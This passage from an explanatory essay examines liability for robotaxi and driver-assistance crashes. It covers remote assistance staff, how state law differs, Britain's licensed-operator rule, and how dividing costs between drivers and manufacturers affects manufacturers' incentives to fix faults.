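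The companies reply that the automated system remains the driver. Waymo's Mauricio Peña told the Senate in February 2026 that remote staff give the vehicle "an input" and that the vehicle is always in charge of the driving task. This follows SAE's definitions, and Waymo's software can reject a suggestion. It is also practical, because the same system counts as the driver for the whole trip, whoever was on duty in the control room. But Koopman points out that SAE's standard wasn't written to decide who owes other people a duty of care. Peña's answer leaves open who is responsible to a victim when remote staff give bad advice.

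The law varies by state. Susanna Gallun, a lawyer at the University of Texas at Austin whom Yoshida interviewed, says Texas treats the automated system as the operator, so claims about the product and the company replace claims against a driver. She thinks laws like this leave remote assistance in a "gray zone". Alabama treats a person who remotely operates a commercial vehicle as its operator, as if they were in the cab, and the employer can also be liable.

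Even in a grey zone, a court might hold a company liable for an assistant's careless answer, because people can be negligent without driving. Koopman, who says he isn't a lawyer, makes a stronger point about cost. An injured cyclist may run out of money arguing about what the assistant's job was, and then about the software, before the case gets to the wrong answer that caused the crash.

Britain's Act partly addresses this by requiring a licensed operator for journeys with no user-in-charge. That operator is responsible for overseeing the vehicle, regardless of the job titles it gives its staff.

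### What changes when the company pays

A law that moves liability from owners to the manufacturer lowers the crash rate only if the manufacturer responds by making the cars safer. The law alone leaves the same cars on the road, with the same software and the same people in them.

The way courts divide liability can affect whether a manufacturer has a financial reason to fix a fault. Suppose a fault causes ten serious crashes a year, each costing the victims $5 million, and a fix that costs $10 million a year would prevent half of them. The fix would prevent $25 million of harm a year. If courts assign 90 percent of the cost to drivers, the manufacturer saves only $2.5 million by fixing the fault and loses money overall. If the manufacturer has to pay for everything, it saves $25 million, which is more than the fix costs. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley,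 2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers makes this kind of argument in the Tesla appeal, saying that liability encourages better and safer products.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin worry that too much liability might stop companies from developing cars that would save lives, so they would limit it. They would not remove it entirely, partly because it gives manufacturers a reason to keep improving. They also would not protect a company that knowingly sold a car with a major defect because the repair was too expensive.

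In the example, five crashes a year remain after the fix. If preventing them would cost $40 million, the manufacturer would save money by paying the victims $25 million instead. Even though it was fully liable, it would have a sound commercial reason to leave a known hazard on the road. An engineer applying the standard of unreasonable risk might have to reject that choice. Liability also covers only harm that somebody can prove and claim for. A crew that jumps clear of a robotaxi in a closed lane may have no injury to sue over.

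A company that volunteers to accept liability for its cars is risking its own money, which is some evidence that it trusts them. But the company can be wrong, as Waymo was about its construction-zone update, or rich enough to afford the losses.

Court judgments also come late. The jury in the Benavides case gave its verdict more than six years after the crash, and by then Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings. A safety case has to be correct about the software now on the road before that software hurts anyone.
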